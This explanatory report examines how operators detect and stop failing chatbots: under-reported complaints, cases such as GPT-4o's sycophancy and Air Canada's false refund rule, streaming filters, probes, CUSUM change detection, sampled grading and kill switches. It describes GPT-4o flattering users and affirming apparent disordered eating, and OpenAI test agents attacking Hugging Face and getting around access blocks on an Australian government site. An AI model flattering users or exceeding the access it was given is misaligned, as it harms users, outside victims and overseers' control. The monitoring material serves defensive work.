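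Medicine is a better comparison, because researchers can sometimes check reports against hospital records. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put the under-reporting of drug side effects as high as 94%. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. Yet staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, so habits and procedures probably matter a great deal. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report 5–10% of side effects, but treats the true extent of under-reporting as unknown.

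The table below applies some of these rates to a chatbot, with s fixed at 10%. None of them measures r for a customer service chatbot.

| Assumed r | Origin of the figure | Expected bad conversations | Wait at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | British consumers contacting a seller about a problem they noticed | 17 | 4 hours |
| 6% | Drug side effects, with under-reporting of 94% | 167 | 1.7 days |
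| 2% | Illustration | 500 | 5 days |
| 0.4% | "Dislike" presses as a share of all signs of dissatisfaction in the Chinese assistant | 2,500 | 25 days |

### From the customer to someone who can act

There is even less evidence about s. According to *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025), a consultancy's account of its American survey, 43% of complaints on social media "vanish", up from 32% in 2022. If that means the company never answered, s was at most 57% for these complaints. It was probably much lower, since the person who answers posts for a parcel firm can rarely switch off its chatbot.

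The Microsoft data on cloud incidents cover only what happens after someone has opened a case. Chen and colleagues found that 14.3% of the generative AI incidents reported by people had to move to another team, compared with about 9% of those raised by monitors. Engineers also took longer to resolve the incidents people reported. An automatic alert usually names the service that failed and links to repair instructions, whereas a customer can only describe a symptom. The data leave out complaints that were lost before becoming incidents, so 38.3%, the share of incidents that people detected, is not an estimate of the share of faults that people catch.

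### Faults that users like

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

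User ratings probably also contributed to the fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which can favour agreeable answers. These ratings record whether users liked a reply, so if users enjoy flattery, collecting more ratings makes a flattering model look better.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night its staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The response gap was therefore about five days, although the new prompt may have ended much of the bad output after three.

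VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints about the flattery. Complaints exposed a fault that the ratings had missed, but ChatGPT's size made this much easier. It had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one affected conversation a week, and only one in a million of those conversations led to an effective complaint, OpenAI would have received the first within about 20 minutes on average. At the same rate, an operator with 100 affected conversations a day would have waited about 27 years.

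If complaints arrived that quickly, OpenAI probably spent most of the weekend working out whether they were right. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so users could not easily connect what they saw with a new version. OpenAI has since said it will announce even subtle changes, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, offer some new models to volunteers first, and block a launch over behavioural problems even when the ratings are good.

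### Faults that users cannot see

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, Moffatt relied on this answer to book a flight and applied for the refund on 17 November. After further emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer on 5 February 2023, and three days later an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words".

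Air Canada acknowledged the fault 89 days after the bad answer, but only three days after it received the screenshot. The employee said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The ruling does not give the date of the update or the number of other passengers who had received the same advice.

Moffatt had little chance to report the error sooner. The chatbot's answer was polite and specific, and it included a link to the page that contradicted it. The tribunal found no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Moffatt telephoned an employee on the first day to ask about the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims. The 90-day window also delayed discovery, because a customer who trusted the answer could wait almost three months before applying and being refused.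 Some customers who were refused may have assumed that they had misread the rule.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked. A language model may have invented the false rule, or it may have come from a badly written script, and a customer could not have told which.

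### Faults that look like normal variation

A chatbot's answers vary in quality even when nothing is broken, and some users are always dissatisfied, so a small deterioration is hard to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

On 5 August Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and two days later it affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour. A faulty setting introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A code change at about the same time exposed an old compiler bug that could remove the most likely next word from the model's choices.

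Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

An invented example shows why the early reports were so easy to miss. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a day and normally gets 200 complaints. Chance typically moves that total up or down by about 14 (the square root of 200). A fault in 0.8% of conversations affects 800 users, and if 2% of them complain, the company gets 16 extra complaints. An excess at least that large occurs by chance on roughly one day in eight. If the fault spreads to 16% of conversations, there are 320 extra complaints, which is far too many to be chance. While the fault is still rare, no single complaint counts as effective in the formula, because the person who reads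 it has no reason to treat it differently from the usual 200.

Anthropic's bugs were harder to find than this example implies. They produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

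The end date of the first bug is debatable. Willison (2025) quotes a notice on Anthropic's status page that dates the bug from 5 August to 4 September, or 30 days. Anthropic later said that it deployed the repair on 4 September. The repair reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September, and Amazon's cloud by 18 September. The fault may therefore have lasted up to 44 days for some customers, though it affected very few requests on Google's and Amazon's clouds.

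### Victims who are not users

Complaints from users don't help when the harm falls on someone else. For example, Grok generated text blaming Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster, which could harm supporters who had never used it. Two incidents in 2026 show how late a company can learn of such harm, though both involved autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing internally rather than a public chatbot.

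OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the first incident covers an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible.

On 18 June another OpenAI agent got around blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its models' activity for misbehaviour, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, and attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the notice went to a public inbox that staff checked once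 a day and that often received hoaxes. The agency passed the matter to the national cyber security centre five days later. This warning went from the AI company to the victim, but like a customer's complaint, it had to get through a general inbox to reach someone who could act.

### Faults nobody thought to test for

A company can test only for faults it has thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, and Woolworths had deliberately written the lines in which its chatbot, Olive, talked about its mother. In both cases, users' objections helped end the bad output.

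User reports can also help engineers locate a fault they already know about. Anthropic says users' examples of unexpected behaviour helped it isolate its three bugs. It removed the code behind the compiler bug from one model, Haiku 3.5, on 4 September. Users then reported problems consistent with the same bug in an older model, Opus 3, and Anthropic rolled back the code there on 12 September. Air Canada's quick response to Moffatt's screenshot suggests that a complaint is more effective when it includes the bad output.

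In the Microsoft data, incidents reported by people were also less likely to be false alarms than those raised by monitors. Chen and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 6.6% for people and 11.0% for monitors. However, the people included Microsoft's own engineers, and customers may be less accurate.

The companies' praise for user feedback can make a failure of testing look unavoidable. OpenAI's expert testers had sensed a problem before the launch. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and says these should catch errors like the misrouted requests. The companies might have found both faults sooner by making better use of internal information.

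### Do amusing failures spread further than harmful ones?

Companies that learn of faults from viral posts will first repair the ones people enjoy sharing, such as a bot writing a poem about its own uselessness. A wrong refund rule is less entertaining to share, and the public learned that Air Canada's chatbot had given one through a ruling 15 months later.

Several harmful failures fit this idea. Journalists exposed MyCity's illegal advice by testing the bot, and NBC found the talking toy's violent stories the same way. Grok's antisemitic posts are evidence against a simple version of the idea, since they were also harmful but drew public criticism within hours. However, Grok posts in public, so no user had to share them.

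None of this evidence measures how harm and humour affect which failures users post. Known cases are a poor sample because they exclude harmful failures that nobody shared or investigated. A proper test would take a random sample of a chatbot's conversations, have reviewers identify the faulty ones and rate them for harm and humour, and then check which ones users had posted. Only the operator has the logs needed to do this. Direct complaints may work differently from viral posts, since people in the British consumer survey often stayed silent when they thought a problem was not serious.

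GPT-4o's sycophancy produced both kinds of output. Much of it was absurd praise for ordinary ideas, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who claimed to embrace hunger and dizziness and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". The user was pretending to have an eating disorder. Someone who really had one might have welcomed the reply or kept it private, and OpenAI would then have received no complaint.

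## What can a company monitor in real time?

A company that runs a chatbot already has the evidence of a failure before any customer reports it. OpenAI's servers, for example, handled every message in which ChatGPT praised hunger, whether or not anyone complained. A company can check each message as it passes through, or count how often something occurs across thousands of messages and look for sudden changes. The counts give much better grounds for switching a system off, even when they come from an imperfect filter.

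### Filters on every message

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The simplest filter checks the reply once it is complete, then approves or blocks it. GOV.UK Chat does this, so its users see nothing until the check is over. Many other chatbots display the text as the model writes it, so a filter that runs at the end acts only after the user has read most of the reply.

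*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks a chatbot's reply sentence by sentence. The software holds back each new sentence while the filter reads it, together with the user's question and everything the model has written so far. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence. The filter estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. If that probability is below a threshold, the software shows the sentence to the user. Otherwise, it ends the reply. Across five test sets, the filter caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences.

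The filter took 36 milliseconds per check. In a simulation with replies of 16 short chunks, making the model wait for every check added a total of 576 milliseconds, while letting it keep writing during the checks added 36. The delay stays this low only if the filter checks each chunk faster than the model writes the next one. When the simulated model wrote 320 tokens a second, it finished each chunk before the filter had checked the previous one, and the added delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

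Some filters check every token and have even less time. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a filter can keep a bad token hidden only if it decides faster than the model produces tokens. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that a filter that writes out its reasoning before each verdict is too slow for repeated checks. The paper proposes a filter that instead produces a single probability and can run again at the end of each sentence.

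Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of flagging an acceptable reply, a filter that checked 16 times would wrongly block about 15% of acceptable replies. Consecutive checks cover nearly the same text, so the real figure would be lower. The token-by-token filter in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In nearly 86% of 813 replies, its first flag fell in the sentence that human reviewers had marked as the start of the unsafe content.

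All of these filters check for harm that is visible in the text. The false refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave contained nothing offensive. To catch it, a filter would have needed the airline's real policy and an instruction to compare the two.

### False alarms and computing costs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every message with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Google DeepMind, where they work, therefore uses a probe, a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. It was about as accurate at recognising requests for help with hacking. Sending a language model the 8% of requests for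 which the probe's results were least certain seemed to reduce errors further, though the margin of error was wide.

Anthropic combines a probe with a second check by a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this system, which ran in the background on Claude's live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the two together flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier Anthropic system. The false alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, since some of the flags were presumably correct. This low figure applies to a narrow subject, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

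| System | What it checks | False alarms | Delay | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (Yu and colleagues) | Each sentence of a reply, for eight kinds of harm | 7.4% of safe replies in five test sets | Catches 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences | 36 milliseconds per check |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B streaming version (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | Each token of a reply | 9.3% in the same test sets, averaging Yu's figures | First flag usually in the right sentence | Rises roughly in line with the length of the reply |
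| Anthropic's two-stage system (Cunningham and colleagues) | Question and reply, for weapons | At most about 0.05% of live traffic | Checks while the model writes | 3.5% of what its previous type of system needed |
| Google DeepMind's probe (Kramár and colleagues) | The user's request, for hacking | 0.7% of short ordinary requests, 6.7% of legitimate security questions | Flags a request before the reply begins | Less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's |

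The false alarm rates in the table are not directly comparable. The academic test sets contain many borderline questions, whereas most messages to a parcel firm are about parcels. A filter's false alarm rate can also vary greatly within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% of those in a harder one. A drugs filter would probably raise more false alarms on a pharmacy's chatbot than on an airline's.

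A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more bad replies. On one of Yu's test sets, Meta's Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6% of safe replies and caught 56% of unsafe ones within two sentences. WildGuard, another filter, caught 83% but wrongly flagged 24%. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack.

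Probes also need access to the model's internals, which a provider has but an operator, such as an airline renting the model, normally does not. The airline has to rely on the provider's probes or run a separate filter on the text.

### Why one flag cannot justify a shutdown

Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages a day, of which 0.1% are bad. A filter catches 90% of the bad ones and has a false alarm rate of 1%. After a day, the results are:

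| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. Because bad messages are rare, even the small share of acceptable messages flagged by mistake outnumbers them, which is known as the base-rate problem. If the company stopped the chatbot at every flag, it would do so about once every eight seconds, usually because of an acceptable message. If staff read every flag at 30 seconds each, they would need about 91 hours of work a day.

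In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09% for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's system achieves that for weapons, but an operator probably can't with a general filter meant to catch rudeness, wrong prices and bad legal advice.

A second check helps if it removes false flags and keeps correct ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models as a second check on alarms from computer networks. In the recommended set-up, Google's Gemini 4 removed 56–75% of the false alarms across three simulated networks without discarding a real attack. In other set-ups, language models also discarded real attacks, which reduced the share of attacks detected from 53% to between 30% and 41%. If a second check on the chatbot removed 75% of the false flags and none of the correct ones, 26% of the remaining flags would be correct.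 Staff would have fewer flags to read, but a single flag still wouldn't justify a shutdown.

Even a correct flag shows only that the chatbot has sent one bad message, and in this example it sends a thousand of those on a normal day. A single reply might be dangerous enough to justify stopping the chatbot, but someone has to read it first.

### Why a rising rate can

If b is the share of messages that are bad, c the share of bad messages that the filter catches, and a its false alarm rate, the share of all messages that it flags is:

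flag rate = b × c + (1 − b) × a

Normally the filter flags 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.089% of messages, or about 109 in every 10,000. If a faulty update raises the share of bad messages to 1%, the filter flags 90 bad messages and 99 acceptable ones, or 189 in total.

The number of flags varies by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of √(10,000 × 0.01089 × 0.98911), or about 10.4. The increase of 80 flags is nearly eight standard deviations, which would practically never happen by chance. A company that handles a million messages a day receives 10,000 in about 14 minutes. More than half of the flags are still false, but that hardly matters for detecting the increase, because the number of false flags has barely changed.

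Smaller faults take much longer to detect. If the share of bad messages only doubled, to 0.2%, the filter would flag nine more messages per 10,000, which is less than one standard deviation. The excess would reach three standard deviations only after about 120,000 messages, or nearly three hours. An operator with 10,000 messages a day would wait twelve days for the same evidence.

The calculation assumes that only the chatbot has changed and that messages are independent, but neither is quite true. A storm that delays thousands of parcels brings angrier customers, and a filter may flag more replies to them even if the chatbot works normally. One user who spends an evening provoking the bot can produce dozens of flags. The company can reduce these effects by counting users instead of messages and comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks.

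### The CUSUM test

A fixed block of 10,000 messages is a slow way to look for a change. If the fault begins halfway through a block, normal messages dilute the evidence. Shorter blocks respond sooner but vary more. The standard solution is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small excesses over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − T − k)

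Here x(t) is the number of flags in the latest block of messages and T is the normal number. The allowance k is usually half the increase the company wants to detect. S starts at zero. In a normal block, x is usually less than T + k, so S stays at or near zero. After a fault, x usually exceeds T + k, so S climbs. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

In the chatbot example, a block of 1,000 messages takes 1.4 minutes and normally produces 10.9 flags. The fault would raise the average by 8, so k is 4. Suppose h is 20. In the invented counts below, the fault begins with block 5.

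| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, x | 11 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

The alarm comes in block 9, about seven minutes after the fault begins. No single block is extraordinary, and a single-block limit low enough to catch the 21 flags in block 7 would produce several false alarms a day, because the company checks a thousand blocks daily. On average, S would cross its limit about nine minutes after the fault begins, when the chatbot has sent around 60 bad messages. With steady, independent traffic, the test would raise a false alarm less than once in five months on average.

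The choice of k also determines which faults the test misses. If the share of bad messages rose to 0.2%, the average would rise to only 11.8 flags per block. That is less than T + k, so S would keep returning to zero. A company can run a second CUSUM with a smaller k to detect such faults, but this means a longer delay or more false alarms.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed chatbots as a problem of detecting a change quickly while limiting false alarms. It suggests that the mathematics may need to allow for messages that depend on earlier ones. A poor description of normal variation can also delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied CUSUM within single replies to find the point where a model starts inventing things. A version that assumed the measurements followed bell curves took 41 tokens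 to react, far longer than the theoretical minimum.

### Totals that need no judgement of quality

Besides the filter's flags, a company can count replies that contain a swear word, replies that refuse a request, conversations that the bot hands to staff, and the words in each reply. The software records each total every few minutes, divides it by the number of messages and compares it with the normal range.

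| Total | Faults that would move it |
|---|---|
| Profanity | An update that lets the bot swear, as DPD's did |
| Refusals | A filter or model that has become too strict |
| Handovers to staff | A broken search index, or a tool that no longer responds |
| Reply length | Cut-off answers, endless repetition, or poems in a parcel service |
| Unexpected alphabets | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, as in one of Anthropic's bugs |

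Checking messages against a word list or counting their characters costs almost nothing. Refusals are harder to count because a model can phrase them in many ways. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) estimated that a small classifier could sort 1,000 refusals for half a cent, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. At those rates, sorting a million messages would cost $5 with the classifier and about $10,000 with GPT-4o.

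An inaccurate classifier is often good enough for monitoring totals. On one test, a version of Qwen3Guard found 98% of refusals, but about one in six of the replies it labelled as refusals was something else. Such errors would be annoying in a filter, but if they occur at a steady rate, they raise the normal total and a fault still shows as an increase.

A company can also compare the whole mix of replies with an earlier one. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose the Kullback–Leibler divergence for detecting such shifts in AI agents:

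D = sum over all categories of p × ln(p / q)

For a chatbot, p would be a category's current share of replies and q its normal share. Suppose the bot normally answers 80% of questions, refuses 10% and hands over 10%. If refusals double to 20% and answers fall to 70%, D rises from 0 to about 0.045. The company learns from ordinary weeks how large D gets by chance. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their system on real data.

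*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) allows a chatbot's current behavior to be compared with either the previous period or a stored baseline. A slow decline could go unnoticed in comparisons with the previous period, because each day looks much like the last, but the gap from a fixed baseline would keep growing.

Watching many totals makes false alarms a problem again. With 20 totals and a check every 15 minutes, a company makes 1,920 comparisons a day. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, staff will get about two a day. Marín and Chaudhary use a standard correction, which divides the permitted chance by the number of totals. That would reduce the false alarms to about one every ten days, but each total would have to move further before it triggered an alarm.

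### A second model that grades a sample

Wrong prices and invented refund rules barely affect any of these totals, so finding them requires checking the conversation against the facts. A company can have a language model do this for a random sample of finished conversations. The model receives the transcript, the documents that the chatbot retrieved and a list of questions, such as whether each statement about refunds agrees with the policy. Staff read the conversations that fail, and the company records the failure rate alongside the totals.

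If grading a conversation costs as much as holding it, grading a 5% sample adds about 5% to the bill. The result may come minutes or hours later, so grading does not protect the user in that conversation.

If the grader reads 5% of conversations and catches 70% of the bad ones it reads, each bad conversation has a 3.5% chance of producing a true flag. The first true flag therefore comes after about 29 bad conversations on average (1 / 0.035). In the earlier example, the first effective complaint came after 500 bad conversations. At 100 bad conversations a day, the first true flag takes about seven hours, while the first effective complaint takes five days. Grading 0.3% of conversations would detect the problem about as quickly as the complaints did.

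A correct flag is useful only if someone recognises it. Suppose an operator has 10,000 conversations a day and 1% are bad. A 5% sample contains 500 conversations, five of them bad. With a 1% false alarm rate, the grader produces eight or nine flags a day, of which three or four are correct. One person can read them all in a morning. At a very large service, the list would be too long to read, and the company would have to rely on the failure rate or on a smaller sample of the flags.

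Marín and Chaudhary object that model graders add delay and cost, and that someone has to supervise them. Grading only a sample of conversations mostly solves the cost problem. The graders still need supervision, and staff usually provide it by grading some of the same conversations and comparing the results.

### Test questions every few minutes

A company can also test its chatbot by sending the live system a fixed set of questions with known answers every few minutes and checking the replies automatically. The questions have to go through the same interface, system prompt, documents and filters as a customer's, because a test of the model alone would miss a fault in the other parts.

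Scheduled test questions are well suited to catching errors about important facts. A few questions about tips, cash and housing vouchers could have exposed the MyCity bot's illegal advice before any journalist did. The test set should also include provocative requests. If DPD had asked its bot every five minutes to swear, it would probably have caught the fault soon after the update.

Asking fifty test questions every five minutes adds 14,400 messages a day, or 1.4% to the traffic of a chatbot that receives a million messages a day. If a fault affects every answer, the company can detect it within five minutes, even when no customers are using the service.

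Intermittent faults are harder to detect with test questions. When Anthropic began misrouting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests, a round of about 50 test questions would have had about a one-in-three chance of including a misrouted one, and the answer to that question might still have been correct. Requests from the same user also tended to stay on the same server, so a test program routed to a healthy server could have missed the fault for days. Sending the questions from several accounts and regions would reduce this risk.

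For questions with no single correct answer, *You've Changed* (2025) compares the style of a model's replies to the same prompts at different times. It measures features such as the number of words and the share of long words, and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of replies used to be shorter than 50 words and 55% are now, the gap at that point is 0.25. With enough replies, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test distinguished between the language models examined and detected subtle tampering with their instructions. It would give an operator some warning that a provider had silently replaced the model, but would not show whether the new one was worse.

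### Complaints and public posts

Automatic sorting shortens the time it takes to handle complaints and raises the share that reach someone able to act, but it doesn't make customers complain more. Software collects emails, app reviews and public posts that mention the company. A language model picks out those about the chatbot, extracts any chatbot replies they quote and groups similar cases. If a group grows unusually fast, the software bypasses the general queue and alerts the team that runs the bot.

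The alert threshold for complaints can be low. If a company normally gets two complaints an hour about its chatbot, it will get eight or more in an hour by chance only about once every 38 days. A single post with a screenshot of an obscene reply deserves attention on its own, since the screenshot shows the failure.

Conversations contain many more signs of trouble than feedback buttons do. In the Chinese assistant that Hong and colleagues studied, users repeated a question about 160 times as often as they pressed the "dislike" button. A rise in repeated questions could reveal a fault well before formal complaints do. This signal would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, since users liked the replies.

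### Watching a small group after an update

Many faults arrive with an update, and the company knows when it releases one. It can give the new version to 1% of users at first and compare their totals with everyone else's. Both groups use the chatbot at the same time, so a storm or a viral post affects them equally.

The fault described earlier raises the share of bad messages from 0.1% to 1%. The difference in flag rates reaches three standard deviations after about 1,500 messages from the new version. That takes 3.6 hours if the new version handles 1% of a million messages a day, and two minutes if it handles all of them. In both cases, users will have received about 15 bad messages by then.

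A small release helps after the monitor has detected a failure, while staff decide what to do. If they need another hour to stop the update, the chatbot sends about 420 more bad messages in a full release and only four in a small one. Starting small therefore suits companies whose staff react more slowly than their monitors, which is probably most of them. The drawbacks are that improvements reach most customers later and the company has to run two versions at once.

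A trial of this kind depends on measuring the right thing, which OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not.

### Faults that monitoring misses

Most filters look for known harms, and a poem about a useless parcel firm fits none of the usual categories. Change detection can help because it flags unusual replies even if nobody predicted how they would differ. But it needs a baseline from a period when the bot was working properly. It could have missed Olive's old scripts, which would have been part of the baseline, and the illegal advice from MyCity's bot, which may have started on its first day.

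Filters are also weaker in some languages. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts the filter finds, on a scale up to 100. WildGuard scored 74.5 on English replies and 44.4 on Arabic ones. The 8B streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored between 73 and 78 in all the languages listed, so a filter can perform similarly across languages.

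A company with a weak filter can miss a complete failure in a minority language. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's messages are in one language, every reply in it is bad, and the filter catches only 20% of them. The company would see fewer than ten extra flags per 10,000 messages, which is within normal variation. If it counted that language separately, it would see ten flags in 50 messages, where about 0.5 is normal. Marín and Chaudhary propose this kind of test, comparing one group with all the others, to find bias against parts of the population. It would work equally well for languages.

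Graders can make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If the same model writes and grades an answer, it may apply the same false rule both times. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers scored attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Two separate language models gave more similar scores than a language model and a probe did, and combining a language model with the probe stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. The probe's mistakes may have been different because a probe reads the model's internal numbers instead of its text.

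Shared blind spots also make the figure of 29 bad conversations unreliable. That figure is based on the grader having a 70% chance of catching any bad conversation it reads. A grader that catches every example of some faults but misses every example of others will find the first kind after an average of 20 bad conversations and will never find the second. A grader from another provider may help, and so does having a person read conversations that no monitor has flagged. Someone who reads 200 random conversations a day has an 87% chance each day of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects 0.1%.

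All of this monitoring affects customers' privacy, because people tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and bereavements. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) raises this concern about monitoring individual queries and notes that the law on it lags behind the technology. Providers' records are of limited help to an operator. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded or have OpenAI retain nothing. An operator that has OpenAI retain nothing and keeps no transcripts itself can still count swear words and refusals as messages pass, but after an alarm it cannot go back to find the first bad reply or the customers who received one.

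## How is a kill switch built, and how can it fail?

When an alarm goes off, a person or a program still has to cut off the faulty part of the chatbot, and the company has to build the means of doing so beforehand. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five ways to restrict an AI model already in use, drawing heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. They wrote for developers of the most capable models, with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics in mind, but most of their options also suit a parcel firm's chatbot.

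| Restriction | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | Equivalent in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some people, or admit only approved ones | Block an abusive account, or keep the bot open only to staff who are testing it |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Limit each customer to 20 messages an hour |
| Capabilities | Shorten the model's memory of a conversation, reset sessions, filter the output | End each conversation after ten messages, or turn off image generation |
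| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit connected tools | Disable refunds or medical questions |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or forbid its return before an independent review | Take the chatbot offline |

Limits on users work against misuse. They do little about a faulty bot, because ordinary customers trigger the fault. A cap on messages reduces the number of bad replies, but it reduces good ones in the same proportion. For a bot that has gone wrong, the useful controls run from narrow to total:

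1. Disable a tool or a topic. If the refund tool pays the wrong amounts, the software stops calling it and the bot still answers questions. A topic is harder to disable, because a filter has to recognise every question that belongs to it.
2. Restore the previous system prompt. This is quick, and it suits a fault that arrived with new instructions.
3. Restore the previous model. At a large service this can be slow. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to replace the sycophantic GPT-4o.
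4. Replace generated text with scripts. The chat window stays open, but customers receive nothing that the model has written.
5. Take the service down. The window disappears, along with the scripts and tools behind it.

O'Brien and colleagues favour narrow options because companies may hesitate to shut down a model that other products depend on. They note that Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. But a narrow control works only if staff know which part is faulty. If they don't, they can change to scripts first and restore the working parts afterwards.

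Most of the technology already exists. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI models in use, and found that major providers had the underlying technology for 15 in production. Ansari assumed that the company wants the controls to work and that users have low to medium skill at evading them.

### A flag outside the chatbot

Developers usually build a kill switch as a feature flag, a setting that turns a function on or off in running software. For a chatbot, the flag might be a database entry that sets generated replies to "on" or "off". Each time a customer sends a message, the software reads the entry before passing the message to the model. If the entry is "off", the customer gets a scripted reply instead. Staff can therefore stop generated replies without installing a new version of the software, which would take longer and could introduce new mistakes during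 an emergency.

Reading a central database for every message would be slow, so each server normally keeps a copy of the flag. The server either requests the current value at intervals or receives each change from the database as it happens. If servers request it every 30 seconds, a change takes 15 seconds on average to reach a server, and 30 at most. For a bot that sends a million messages a day, 1% of them bad, the average delay lets through about two more bad messages.

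The company's servers have to check the kill switch. If the customer's phone app checks it instead, an app opened yesterday may still be using yesterday's value.

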